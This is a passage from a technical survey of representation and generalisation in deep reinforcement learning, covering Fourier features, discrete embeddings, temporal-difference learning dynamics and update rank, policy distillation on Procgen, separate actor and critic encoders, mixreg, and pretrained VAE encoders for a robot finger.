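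In a task where a robot arm lifts a cube in front of one of 88 indoor scenes, 8% of an image's nearest neighbours in the VIBES embedding shared its scene, compared with 41% for DreamerV3. If an encoder ignored the scene completely, about 1% would. Yet the rewards in this task did not differ significantly (607 for DreamerV3 and 562 for VIBES). DreamerV3 had about three times as many parameters as VIBES, which may have left it enough capacity to represent both the background and the cube.

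## Abrupt value functions: Fourier features and discrete embeddings

Bisimulation methods give similar representations to states that behave alike, so an agent can learn about many states from one sample. But an agent can also generalise too widely. If the value function changes sharply between neighbouring states, a network biased towards smooth functions will give both states roughly the same value, even when its training data contain the correct value for each.

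### A simple problem with a rough solution

Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, built a problem small enough to solve exactly. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward equals the state. For each of the two actions, the next state is a fixed zigzag function of the current state, made of straight lines that meet at ten turning points of random height. Despite these simple rules, the optimal value function rises and falls abruptly across the whole range of states.

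The roughness comes from adding up future rewards. Such a zigzag has an average slope between 3 and 4, so trajectories from nearby states usually separate faster than discounting shrinks their differences. The value function also has a kink wherever the better of the two actions changes.

A simpler case shows the role of the discount factor. Suppose there is one action, which doubles the state and keeps only the fractional part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. Let the reward be sin(2πs), which completes one wave between 0 and 1. After t steps, the reward as a function of the starting state s is sin(2π·2^t·s), which completes 2^t waves and is discounted by γ^t. The value function is the sum of these discounted rewards. The table shows how much of its variance comes from the higher-frequency terms.

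| Discount factor | From 2 or more waves | From 1,024 or more waves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 25% | almost 0% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 82% |

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in their random problems. High frequencies made up more of the optimal value function both when the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.99 and when the agent looked further ahead.

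They adapted their problem from *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019). In that paper's main example, both actions double the state, and one of them also adds a tiny amount. Doubling shifts every binary digit of the state one place to the left. The reward is roughly the first digit, so the agent earns more when more 1s arrive there. With H = 1/(1 − γ), the best policy depends only on digit H + 1, which it flips if it is 0. That digit alternates as the state moves from 0 to 1, so the policy has 2^(H+1) separate pieces, which is 2,048 for γ = 0.9 and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for γ = 0.99. Dong and colleagues prove that any policy earning at least 92% of the best possible reward also needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H.

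Problems like this sometimes arise by chance too. Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with a horizon of ten steps and at most four straight pieces per action. In 8.6% of them, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. When they designed the generator to produce stronger fluctuations, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of the problems.

### Why a network underfits the right answers

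Yang and colleagues trained a four-layer network with 400 units per layer on both actions from 1,000 evenly spaced states. They used fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a network to temporal-difference targets. After 400 passes through the data, the learned function was far too smooth.

The same network still underfitted after 400 epochs when trained directly on the true optimal values, so the targets were not the cause. A network with 12 layers did no better. But the original four-layer network fitted well after 2,000 epochs, so it was large enough and had only needed more training.

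The neural tangent kernel explains the delay. When a training step corrects the prediction for one state, it also shifts the predictions for others, because they all depend on the same weights. The kernel measures how strongly two states are linked in this way:

K(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x) · ∇_θ f(x′),

where f(x) is the network's prediction and ∇_θ f(x) lists how quickly that prediction changes with each weight. If the prediction at x′ is too low by e, a gradient step of size η on that state raises the prediction at x by about η·K(x, x′)·e. The kernel therefore acts as the network's own measure of which states are neighbours.

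In a very wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training. The error over all training states then splits into separate patterns, the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix, and each shrinks at its own rate:

error in pattern i after t steps = e^(−ηλ_i·t) × its initial error,

where λ_i is the pattern's eigenvalue. Li and Pathak (2021), in *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features*, consider inputs spaced evenly around a circle, where the patterns are waves. For an ordinary network with ReLU units, the eigenvalue falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so a wave ten times as fast takes about 100 times as many steps to learn. By the time the slow wave has lost 99% of its error, the fast one has lost less than 5%. This preference for slowly varying functions is called spectral bias.

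### Fourier features and their bandwidth

To counter the bias, Yang and colleagues replace the network's first layer with

sin(Wx + c).

The entries of W start as random numbers with standard deviation πb/d, where d is the number of inputs and b is a setting called the bandwidth. The entries of c start as random shifts between −π and π, and training then adjusts both W and c. With large weights, each sine completes many cycles over the input range, so two nearby states get quite different features, while small weights give them nearly the same features. Like the tanh encoding in the ant maze, this layer adds no information but changes which states are close together.

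Li and Pathak derived a formula for the kernel of a similar network with two layers. For inputs of length 1 at distance r,

K = (2 − r²/2) × e^(−σ²r²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the first layer's weights and so plays the role of the bandwidth. Dividing by the value at r = 0 gives the share of a correction that carries over to another state:

| Distance between states | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 10 |
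|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With σ = 1, correcting one state changes the predictions for most others. With σ = 10, it affects only a small neighbourhood, so the network can learn different values for nearby states with less interference between their corrections. In the one-dimensional problem, a network with Fourier features fitted the value function almost perfectly after 400 epochs, and larger bandwidths recovered sharper detail.

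More local generalisation should also make temporal-difference learning more stable. An update that raises the value of one state may also raise the value of the next state, and therefore the update's own target. Yang and colleagues cite a 2019 theorem by Achiam and colleagues that guarantees convergence if updating any state has a small enough effect on the values of the others. When all states are equally common in the data, these effects may add up to at most (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) of the effect on the updated state itself. This limit is 5.3% for γ = 0.9 and 0.5% for γ = 0.99. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and ordinary networks often learn without meeting it.

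### Results on simulated robots

Yang and colleagues tested Fourier features with soft actor-critic on eight DeepMind Control tasks that used coordinates as input, replacing one network layer with a Fourier layer of the same size. This sped up learning on the harder tasks, mostly those with many inputs, but made little difference on the simpler ones. On a four-legged running task, the agent matched the ordinary network's performance with one sixth as many training updates, which cut the running time by 32%. Fourier features in the policy alone did not help, so the gain came from the critic.

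They then removed the target network, a delayed copy of the critic that most agents use to keep the targets from shifting with every update. Without it, ordinary networks failed on all eight tasks. The Fourier networks performed as well as before on two tasks, did worse but still learned on three, and failed on the other three: making a one-legged robot hop, making a humanoid run and swinging up a two-part pendulum. Local generalisation therefore made learning more stable but did not fully replace the target network.

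Yang and colleagues found no clear gain with images as input. They put a sine layer at the start of the convolutional network in an agent trained with image shifts. Its scores varied less between runs than the standard agent's but stayed within that agent's range.

It is also unclear how often real tasks have value functions as rough as those in the one-dimensional problems. Dong and colleagues searched several robot benchmarks for a realistic task whose Q-function a large enough network could not represent, and found none. *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about the rewards, the required network size grows only polynomially with the number of state dimensions and with 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable error. These results concern what a network can represent, and learning such a function may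 still take a long time, as the 2,000 epochs showed.

### Faster fitting or less noise?

Li and Pathak developed a nearly identical layer at about the same time but gave the opposite reason for using it. They argue that an ordinary network learns high frequencies too readily and so fits the noise in its own temporal-difference targets, much as Cetin and colleagues found in image encoders. They therefore start with small weights, which make the sines vary slowly, and pass on the original input together with the sines. They report moderate gains when the inputs are coordinates and large gains when they are images.

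The bandwidths Yang and colleagues used on the robot tasks do not settle the question. Their best starting values were between 0.0001 and 0.003. With weights that small, each sine covers only a tiny part of a wave, so the layer starts out almost linear.

Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, tracked both versions through training. Unless the weights started too large, they grew to about the same size in both, equivalent to a bandwidth of around 2, so both versions ended up with high-frequency features regardless of why each was chosen. This supports Yang and colleagues' account of the final network, although smooth features may still help early in training, when the targets are noisiest.

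High-frequency features also made agents more sensitive to noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained agents on clean coordinates and added random noise to them at test time. A moderate amount of noise removed the advantage of the Fourier features. On the running task for the four-legged robot, the Fourier agent did better than the ordinary agent when there was little noise, but with moderate noise it scored about 250 after 900,000 steps, while the ordinary agent scored about 400. The two agents differed only in their critics, and a critic plays no part in choosing actions at test time, so the Fourier critic must have led to a policy that was more sensitive to noise.

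A further experiment by Mavor-Parker and colleagues shows the problem more directly. They trained two networks on the true state values in Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, but withheld some regions of the state space. The network with high-frequency features fitted the training regions more precisely than the ordinary network, but failed in the withheld regions, where the ordinary network generalised well.

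Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, keeps the frequencies from growing too high. Under moderate noise, Fourier agents with weight decay matched or beat ordinary agents without it. But weight decay also helped the ordinary agents, which then did at least as well as the Fourier agents on all eight tasks.

### Smoothness above a chosen distance

Where a value function jumps, the size of the jump matters. Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2021), in *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces*, point out that jumps are normal in tasks with a goal, because the number of steps to the goal is a whole number. In their example, an agent swims along a line against a current and earns a large reward on reaching position 1. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the agent advances by 0.1 per step, the value is 0.9 at position 0.9, where the agent needs one step, and 0.81 just below it, where the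 agent needs two. The Lipschitz constant is infinite, even though the value drops by only 0.09 at that point.

Gottesman and colleagues therefore ignore pairs of states that are closer than a chosen distance α:

L_α = the largest value of |Q(x) − Q(x′)| / d(x, x′) over all pairs with d(x, x′) ≥ α.

In the swimming example, L_α is about 1.7 for α = 0.1 and about 0.84 for α = 0.5 when computed from the value of the best action in each state before the goal. L_α is finite for any bounded function on a bounded space, whereas the ordinary Lipschitz constant can be infinite.

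The size of the jumps is also limited. If rewards are never negative and the agent can always move between two nearby states in one step, their values differ by at most a fraction 1 − γ of the larger one, because the agent could move from the worse state to the better one and continue from there. For γ = 0.9, the limit is 10%, which is the drop from 0.9 to 0.81. This argument holds only if distance reflects travel time, and in a walled maze, states with similar coordinates can be many steps apart.

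Ignoring fine detail gives tighter bounds far from the samples and looser ones close to them. Even with unlimited data, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on a value stays at about 2αL_α, or 0.34 for α = 0.1 in the example. Gottesman and colleagues also ran an existing algorithm that uses an assumed Lipschitz constant to decide where to explore. Over 50 episodes of the swimming task, it collected the most reward with a constant of about 1, close to the overall slope of the staircase. With much larger constants, it spent too long exploring because each sample gave too little information about nearby points.

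A smooth approximation can be good enough for these tasks because the jumps are small and all in the same direction. But in the zigzag problem, the changes between neighbouring states are large and go in both directions, so a smooth approximation loses most of the information about which action is better.

### Embeddings made of near-discrete groups

Fourier features change the network's input. Another way to separate nearby states is to make the embedding itself sparse or discrete. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor–Critic Agents*, divide the outputs of a hidden layer into L groups of V numbers and apply

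exp(z_v/τ) / Σ_u exp(z_u/τ)

within each group, where the sum runs over the group's V numbers and τ is a temperature. The results in each group are positive and add up to 1. A group with outputs 2, 0, 0 and 0 becomes 0.71, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.5 it becomes 0.95, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, which is close to a choice of one option out of four.

In the fully discrete limit, two embeddings that differ in m groups are √(2m) apart, whichever options they use. Learning about one state can still generalise to another that shares most of its groups, while a difference in a single group is enough to represent an abrupt change in value.

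Obando-Ceron and colleagues added this layer to FastTD3, an algorithm that trains on many simulations in parallel, and ran it on five tasks in which a simulated humanoid stands, walks, runs, climbs stairs or slides. With the layer, agents learned faster and reached higher scores over six runs per task. The layer helped most when added to the policy and less when added only to the critic. Yang and colleagues found the reverse for Fourier features, so the two methods probably solve different problems. The layer had little effect on training time. The walking task took 2 hours 42 minutes instead of 2 hours 31, and the sliding task took 11 minutes less than without the layer.

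The layer also improved the average performance of PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, on 28 Atari games with three runs each. It improved PQN, which learns only a value function, in a few games but not on average.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues attribute the gains to stability. When an agent's targets keep changing, many units in its network can become inactive and the features can become nearly redundant. The layer prevents a whole group from becoming inactive because each group's outputs always add up to 1, and the agents that used it in the policy kept more independent features. The layer also outperformed vector quantisation, which replaces each output vector with the nearest entry from a learned list, on the five humanoid tasks. None of these tests isolates the effect of distance between states, so they do not show that sharper boundaries caused the gains.

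### The same codes written in two ways

Meyer, White and Machado (2023), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, separated the arrangement of information from its content. They used small grid worlds in which an agent sees the map as an image and has to reach a green square, sometimes by passing through a gap in a wall or by picking up a key and opening a door. They used an encoder based on vector quantisation to turn each image into several codes from a learned list, then trained two models to predict the next codes. One model received each code as a vector of 64 continuous numbers, and the other received it as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position of the chosen code and 0 in the other 63.

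Both models received the same information in the same number of inputs, but the one with one-hot vectors predicted the agent's movements far more accurately over 20 runs. In the continuous version, two codes may be close by chance even if they mean different things, whereas one-hot codes are all equally far apart, so two images are close only if they share codes.

Compared with ordinary continuous encoders, discrete codes mainly helped small models to predict rare events, such as picking up the key. With enough hidden units, all the methods became equally accurate. A larger model could therefore make up for a less convenient representation, as training for 2,000 epochs did in the one-dimensional problem.

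Meyer and colleagues also trained policies with PPO. At first the discrete codes did worse than the other learned representations, because their encoder took longer to train. When policy training began only after all the encoders were about equally accurate, agents with discrete codes needed a third to half as many updates as those with an ordinary continuous encoder. The same was true of agents with a sparse continuous encoding that turns each number into a soft one-hot vector.

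In a further test, the walls, keys and doors moved every 40,000 steps in one environment and every 100,000 in the other. Agents with discrete codes earned the most reward per layout in both. Their encoder's error also rose less after each change, so separating the codes did not stop the encoder from generalising to new layouts. However, grid worlds are made of discrete objects and positions, which may suit discrete codes better than a robot's continuous movements would.

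### How wide a neighbourhood should be

Suppose a flat boundary divides a space of width 1 in each dimension, with different values on either side. An agent spaces its samples evenly so that every state is within distance r of a sample in each dimension, and it shares values within that distance.

| Radius | Samples in one dimension | Samples in six dimensions | States that may receive a value from the wrong side |
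|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 15,625 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 50 | about 16 billion | 2% |

A narrower neighbourhood keeps the boundary sharper but needs more samples, and the number needed rises steeply with the number of dimensions. A narrow neighbourhood works better in the one-dimensional problem of Yang and colleagues because the data already contain 1,000 positions on a single line, without noise. The running robot has 78 readings, and its agent sees only a small part of the possible states, so a narrow neighbourhood made the agent more sensitive to noise.

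The table assumes a fixed distance, but a different representation can remove the conflict. In Dong and colleagues' example, the best policy for γ = 0.9 changes at 2,047 places along the line, but it depends only on the eleventh binary digit of the state. The optimal value function is a fractal along the line, but their formula for it is a constant plus a weighted sum of the digits. An agent that received the digits as separate inputs could therefore generalise across half the state space without smoothing over the points where the policy changes.

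## Mountain Car to Procgen: how temporal-difference training changes generalisation between states

Designers can change how widely an agent generalises by building Fourier features or discrete codes into its network. Training can also change it, even when the architecture stays the same. In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) argue that temporal-difference learning makes a network treat states more and more separately, so that it fits the states it trains on but generalises poorly to others.

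Their argument is based on interference, which is how much an update at one state changes the predictions at other states. A lookup table has no interference. In a network, interference can improve the estimates at similar states but make others worse, a trade-off that *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a "generalization dilemma".

### Why rough errors shrink first

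Suppose an agent uses a lookup table to estimate the values of a fixed policy. Let V be its estimates, V^π the true values, R the expected rewards and P the matrix of transition probabilities. On average, a temporal-difference update with step size η changes V by η(R + γPV − V). Since the true values satisfy V^π = R + γPV^π, the error E = V − V^π changes by

−η(I − γP)E.

If E is an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ, then PE = λE, and each update multiplies the error by 1 − η(1 − γλ). With small steps, this becomes

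error at time t = exp(−t(1 − γλ)) × initial error,

where t is the number of updates times η. Lyle and colleagues assume that P has a full set of real eigenvectors. Any error is then a sum of them, and each part shrinks at its own rate.

As in the successor representation, a pattern with λ close to 1 changes slowly along the agent's path, while one with a negative λ tends to switch sign at every step. An agent that trains on full returns, the discounted sums of the rewards received after each state, moves each estimate straight towards the true value, so all parts of its error shrink as exp(−t). The table compares this method with temporal-difference training for γ = 0.99.

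| λ | Rate, 1 − γλ | Time to remove 99% of the error | Time with full returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0199 | 231 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 9.1 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| −0.5 | 1.495 | 3.1 | 4.6 |

The rough component in the last row shrinks about 75 times faster than the smooth one in the first. To see why, suppose every estimate is 10 too low. The target uses the discounted estimate at the next state, so it is 9.9 too low, and the update is based on an error of only 0.1. If the estimates instead alternate between 10 too high and 10 too low from one step to the next, the target is wrong in the opposite direction from the estimate, and the update is based on an error of 19.9.

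The slow components are usually also the most important. The true value function weights each pattern in the rewards by 1/(1 − γλ), as the successor representation does, so smooth patterns dominate it. But if all estimates start at zero, each pattern at first grows in proportion to its share of the rewards, so early estimates look like a scaled-down copy of the reward function. The long-term structure appears only later.

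"Smooth" here refers to changes from one step to the next, which may not match the distance between images. Lyle and colleagues give the example of a door between two levels of a video game. The frames just before and after the door are one step apart but may look completely different.

### From tables to networks

Lyle and colleagues first checked the formula on Mountain Car. They divided the car's positions and velocities into a grid and computed the eigenvectors for a near-optimal policy. The value function is mostly smooth but has a sharp edge, and representing the edge requires some rough eigenvectors. As they trained a table to predict these values, the error along 25 eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues fell faster than the error along the 25 smoothest.

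A network could behave differently, because it shares weights between states and tends to learn smooth functions first. One experiment tested the hypothesis that fitting rough targets early has a lasting effect, by training networks on rapidly varying sine waves and then on a value function. Afterwards, they interpolated badly between the training states. Sine waves are only a stand-in for early temporal-difference targets, so the experiment shows that such damage is possible, but not how much of it occurs in an ordinary agent.

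Lyle and colleagues also tested what can be learned from early targets. On randomly generated graphs, they fitted values using only the 20 smoothest eigenvectors of a random walk. Training on more states improved predictions for other states when the targets added up rewards over many steps, but not when they covered only a few steps, because those targets contained too little information about the smooth part of the value function.

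Wide generalisation can also make value estimates inaccurate or unstable. Lyle and colleagues tested an agent that always moved to the next state in a ring of 50 and updated its estimates only in the first 40. They used a kernel method, in which each update spreads over a chosen distance. With a short distance, the agent fitted the 40 states well but predicted zero in the other ten. With a long distance and full returns, it predicted the other ten better but blurred the jump in value at the reward. When it used temporal-difference learning with the same long distance and γ = 0.99, the estimates diverged. Weak interference between states can therefore make learning more stable, though it limits generalisation.

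### Update rank

To measure interference in full-sized agents, Lyle and colleagues introduced the update rank:

1. They sample a set of transitions from the agent's experience.
2. For each transition, they take one training step from the current weights and record how the prediction changes at every sampled state. These changes form one row of a matrix.
3. They count the matrix's singular values that exceed a tenth of the largest.

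For a lookup table, only the diagonal entries are nonzero, so the update rank equals the number of distinct states. If a single weight determines every prediction, all rows are proportional and the update rank is 1. Suppose there are 100 states, and each update changes its own state by 1 and every other state by 0.5. The largest singular value is 50.5 and the others are 0.5, so the update rank is 1. If each update changes the other states by only 0.01, the largest singular value is 1.99 and the others are 0.99, so the update rank is 100.

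The update rank of deep Q-networks trained on Atari started low but had risen sharply after 5 million frames. In games with frequent rewards, their update matrices came to resemble those of a lookup table, and interference was weaker than in an untrained network. Agents that received no rewards kept a low rank, as the theory predicts, because their targets contained no rough components. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, had already found that temporal-difference learning tends to produce weak interference and poor generalisation, while supervised learning seems to have the opposite effect.

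The results were less clear-cut for agents that learn a policy directly. Lyle and colleagues compared two such agents on Procgen games: PPO, which used one encoder for its policy and critic, and DAAC, which used two separate networks. DAAC's critic, which learned only from value targets, had the highest update rank in every game, at least early in training. The policies had the lowest rank at first, but in some games their rank later exceeded the critic's. The comparison is inexact because the update matrix contains changes in estimated value for a critic and changes in action probabilities for a policy.

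### Procgen and distillation

Procgen's 16 games include mazes, platform games and space shooters. Levels of the same game differ in layout and often in background, but share the same rules. The agent sees 64 by 64 pixel images. It can't succeed on the test levels by memorising what to do in each training image.

If training on early targets makes a network memorise, a new network never trained on them should generalise better. Lyle and colleagues tested this with post-training distillation. They recorded the action probabilities of a trained agent (the teacher) as it played the training levels, then trained a freshly initialised network (the student) to reproduce them. The student learned no value function, and its targets stayed fixed.

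The researchers first tried distillation on four Atari games. Students that imitated the teacher's actions matched or nearly matched its performance in three of them. These students were also more likely than the teacher to keep the same action when the researchers added noise to the image, and they behaved more consistently on blends of two images. Students that copied the teacher's Q-values also became more robust, but by a smaller amount.

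On Procgen, students distilled from PPO agents scored significantly better than their teachers on new levels of five games: Bigfish, Caveflyer, Chaser, Climber and Bossfight. Lyle (2022) describes the results more cautiously in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, a doctoral thesis that extends the paper. Distillation narrowed the generalisation gap slightly in most games, though not in Maze, and had mixed effects where the gap was large. In two games where the teacher had almost no gap, the student did better on both training and test levels, which suggests that memorisation had also held the teacher back in training.

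The thesis also notes that this explanation is limited because the update rank measures generalisation between images from the training levels, and a new level may look quite different. More interference within the training levels helps on new levels only if they are similar enough.

### Other reasons why distillation helps

Distillation removes the temporal-difference targets, but it also gives the student a fixed dataset and a newly initialised network. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) note that the theory of Lyle and colleagues explains the gains from distillation only indirectly, because it concerns value functions, while students copy policies. They instead studied the student's data and the effect of averaging several students.

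In their main example, a robot arm has to reach a goal, and the position of its shoulder around the goal varies. The best movement is the same relative to the arm wherever the shoulder is. Under strong assumptions, including very wide networks and an optimal teacher, they bound the loss in reward on new positions by

L_R / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_P(1 + L_π))] × (κC₁ + C₂/√N).

Here N is the number of students whose outputs the agent averages, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and κ measures how far a new position can be from the nearest training position. The bound holds only if γL_P(1 + L_π) is below 1, the same condition that guarantees a smooth value function for a Lipschitz policy.

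For rotations in a plane, κ is 2 sin(θ/2), where θ is the largest angle from a new position to the nearest training position. The table gives the average return of a single student over 20 runs. Returns on the training positions were between 1.16 and 1.17 in every case.

| Training positions | Largest angle | κ | Return on new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90° | 1.41 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 45° | 0.77 | 0.78 |
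| 8 | 22.5° | 0.39 | 1.11 |

With four training positions, averaging ten students raised the return on new positions from 0.78 to 0.86, and averaging 100 raised it to 0.98. None of these students used temporal-difference learning, so the differences must come from the data and the averaging. This matches the covering argument, since with more training positions, each new position is closer to one seen in training.

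Weltevrede and colleagues found the same pattern in a four-room grid world that does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Students did better on new layouts when their data included more varied starting points, and groups of ten outperformed single students. The best group generalised significantly better than its teacher, with only about 12% more environment steps.

Distillation can also improve generalisation during reinforcement learning, without removing temporal-difference learning. In *Representation Convergence*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained two PPO agents side by side on Procgen and had each learn to match the other's action probabilities. They report consistently better generalisation, although both agents were still training critics. They attribute this to the two agents picking up different irrelevant cues. For example, one agent might learn to go right whenever the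 background is red, because its coins happened to be there. If the other has seen red levels with coins on the left, matching its actions discourages the shortcut.

### Separate encoders for policy and value

A more direct way to protect the policy is to give it its own encoder, as DAAC does, so that errors in the value estimates can't reshape its representation. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, examined what each encoder then learns. They trained PPO and two related algorithms on Procgen with shared and separate encoders and estimated how much information each embedding contained. For PPO, the changes relative to a shared encoder were:

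| Information about | Policy encoder | Value encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the image comes from | −20% | +35% |
| The state's value | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive images | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two images are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues prove that the gap between training and new levels is at most proportional to the square root of the first quantity, measured in the policy's embedding. Reducing this quantity by 20% therefore lowers the bound by about 11%.

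An agent may need more information to predict its future reward than to act well. For example, an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line only needs to know whether the current part is defective to act well. To predict its future reward, it also needs to know how many parts are left, which varies between levels. If the policy and value function share an encoder, the encoder has to keep both kinds of information, and the policy may use the number of parts left to recognise a level and recall what to do there.

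A PPO agent with separate encoders outperformed one with a shared encoder and four times as many parameters, so the extra weights in separate encoders do not explain the improvement. The result supports the prediction that a policy generalises better without the critic's influence. However, the assembly-line argument would apply even if the critic learned from full returns, because values differ between levels. The study measures information, not interference or smoothness, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from avoiding rough early targets.

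Value information can also help a policy. The two related algorithms train the policy's encoder to predict values and perform better for it, provided that they use large batches of varied experience. Garcin and colleagues suggest that such batches favour information that holds across levels. By contrast, adding MICo, a bisimulation method, to the policy's encoder usually made its embedding more informative about values and levels, and generally lowered scores.

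### Mixing observations from different levels

Instead of shielding the policy, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization*, train the whole network to be smoother. Their method, called mixreg, blends pairs of observations from the agent's experience, along with their targets:

mixed image = w × first image + (1 − w) × second image,

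mixed target = w × first target + (1 − w) × second target.

If the first image's weight, w, is 0.7 and the two value targets are 10 and 4, the network should predict 8.2 for the blended image. Actions can't be averaged, so the agent uses the action from the image with the larger weight. The weight w is random and usually close to 0 or 1, so most blends look like one image with a faint trace of the other.

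Wang and colleagues trained PPO agents on 500 levels of six Procgen games and tested them on new levels, with three runs per game. Mixreg clearly beat ordinary PPO on average. Random crops, coloured patches and random convolution did worse than mixreg, and in some games worse than ordinary PPO. Mixreg also improved Rainbow, an agent that learns only values.

To measure smoothness, they sampled a million pairs of images and divided the distance between the two embeddings by the distance between the images. The largest ratio, an estimate of the encoder's Lipschitz constant, was lower with mixreg. This is weak evidence because, as with the features written by GPT-4, rescaling the embeddings alone can lower the ratio.

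Two other tests are more informative. When Wang and colleagues blended the images but not the targets, the learned value functions were less smooth, and in some games the agents did no better than ordinary PPO. They also froze the trained encoders and retrained only the final layers on the test levels. Agents with mixreg encoders scored much higher, so mixreg had improved the representation and not just the final layers.

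Still, mixreg assumes that values change linearly between images, which needn't match how they change between states. In the sliding-dot example, an equal blend of frames with the dot at positions 10 and 70 shows two grey dots. Its target is the value for position 40, but neither grey dot overlaps the dot in the real frame for that position. Mixreg may help partly by preventing the network from relying on small details of individual images.

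### Networks that are too smooth and networks that are not smooth enough

These results can be reconciled with those of Yang and colleagues, whose networks were too smooth to fit abrupt value functions. Yang and colleagues studied how quickly a network fits the states in its data, while Lyle and colleagues studied how a trained network behaves on other states. An untrained network has strong interference between states, so it struggles to fit abrupt changes. As temporal-difference learning continues, interference weakens and the network generalises less well.

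The two tendencies can also act at the same time. For example, suppose a network trained on full returns learns a one-cycle wave over a ring of 100 states 100 times faster than a ten-cycle wave, because of its spectral bias. For a random walk on this ring with γ = 0.99, temporal-difference learning multiplies each rate by 1 − γλ, which is 0.012 for the one-cycle wave and 0.199 for the ten-cycle wave. The network then learns the one-cycle wave only six times faster. In this example, the training rule weakens the network's bias towards smooth functions but does not reverse it. The calculation assumes that the links between states stay fixed, but the update-rank measurements show that they change during training.

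Experiments on the robot tasks and the withheld regions of Mountain Car directly tested both the benefit and the drawback of more local generalisation in a critic. Lyle and colleagues' claim that update rank rises is well supported in Atari games with frequent rewards. Their further claim, that rough early targets lead to poor scores on new levels, has only indirect support from experiments with distillation and separate encoders, which each change several things at once.

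The formula itself suggests that this effect should be weaker in the PPO agents used for most of the Procgen tests. PPO's value targets blend returns over different numbers of steps. In the settings that Wang and colleagues used, γ was 0.999 and each further step in the blend had 0.95 times the weight of the one before. For a fixed policy, this changes the rate from 1 − γλ to

(1 − γλ)/(1 − 0.95γλ).

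A component with λ = −0.5 would shrink about 136 times faster than one with λ = 0.99 under one-step targets, but only 5.6 times faster under the blended targets. A more direct test of the explanation than distillation would be to train otherwise identical critics on one-step targets, blended targets and full returns, then compare their update ranks and their errors on new levels.

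## A robot arm with frozen encoders: representations trained before the policy

An encoder that finishes training before the agent sees any reward cannot fit the noise in early temporal-difference targets. It can also learn from ordinary images, which are much easier to collect than robot experience, and be reused for many tasks. But its training contains no information about which differences between images matter for a task, so how useful its neighbourhoods are to the agent depends on which images the training objective places close together.

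### How a variational autoencoder arranges images

A variational autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for every coordinate of the code. Training draws a random code from that Gaussian, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from it. The loss for one image is

reconstruction error + β × Σ_i ½(μ_i² + σ_i² − 1 − ln σ_i²).

The sum measures how far the code's distribution is from a standard Gaussian, and β sets its weight. A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 carries no information and adds nothing to the sum. A coordinate with μ = 1 adds 2.3 if σ = 0.1 and 4.6 if σ = 0.01. Because narrow spreads add more, the spreads tend to stay wide enough for the codes of different images to overlap.

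When the codes for two images overlap, the decoder confuses the images, which causes the least error if they look alike. For the sliding dot, error is therefore lowest when frames that share pixels have neighbouring codes. These overlaps between neighbours can put all the frames in order of the dot's position, which pixel distance alone does not do.

The order in which an autoencoder learns features still depends on how much each one reduces the pixel error. With pixel values between 0 and 1, leaving a 6-by-6-pixel object out of the reconstruction gives a squared error of at most 36, while getting the brightness of a whole 84-by-84 image wrong by 0.1 gives an error of about 71. An autoencoder with little room in its code may therefore keep the lighting and lose the object, even if the task depends on the object.

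### 240 encoders and one robot finger

*Representation Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2021) is the largest test of such encoders. Its final version is *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022). The robot, a single finger with three joints, has to touch a cube in a bowl-shaped arena or push it to a target.

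The researchers trained 240 variational autoencoders on simulated images in which seven factors varied: the arm's three joint angles and the cube's two position coordinates, rotation and colour. Each encoder reduces an image to ten numbers. Half of the encoders were also trained with weak supervision to encourage disentanglement, where each number tracks only one factor.

They then froze the encoders and trained policies with soft actor-critic. Each policy received the ten numbers, the true joint angles and velocities, and in the pushing task also the target position, so it needed the encoder mainly to find the cube. They trained 4,800 policies for reaching and 960 for pushing, and the same number again with a penalty on the first layer's weights, for a total of 11,520.

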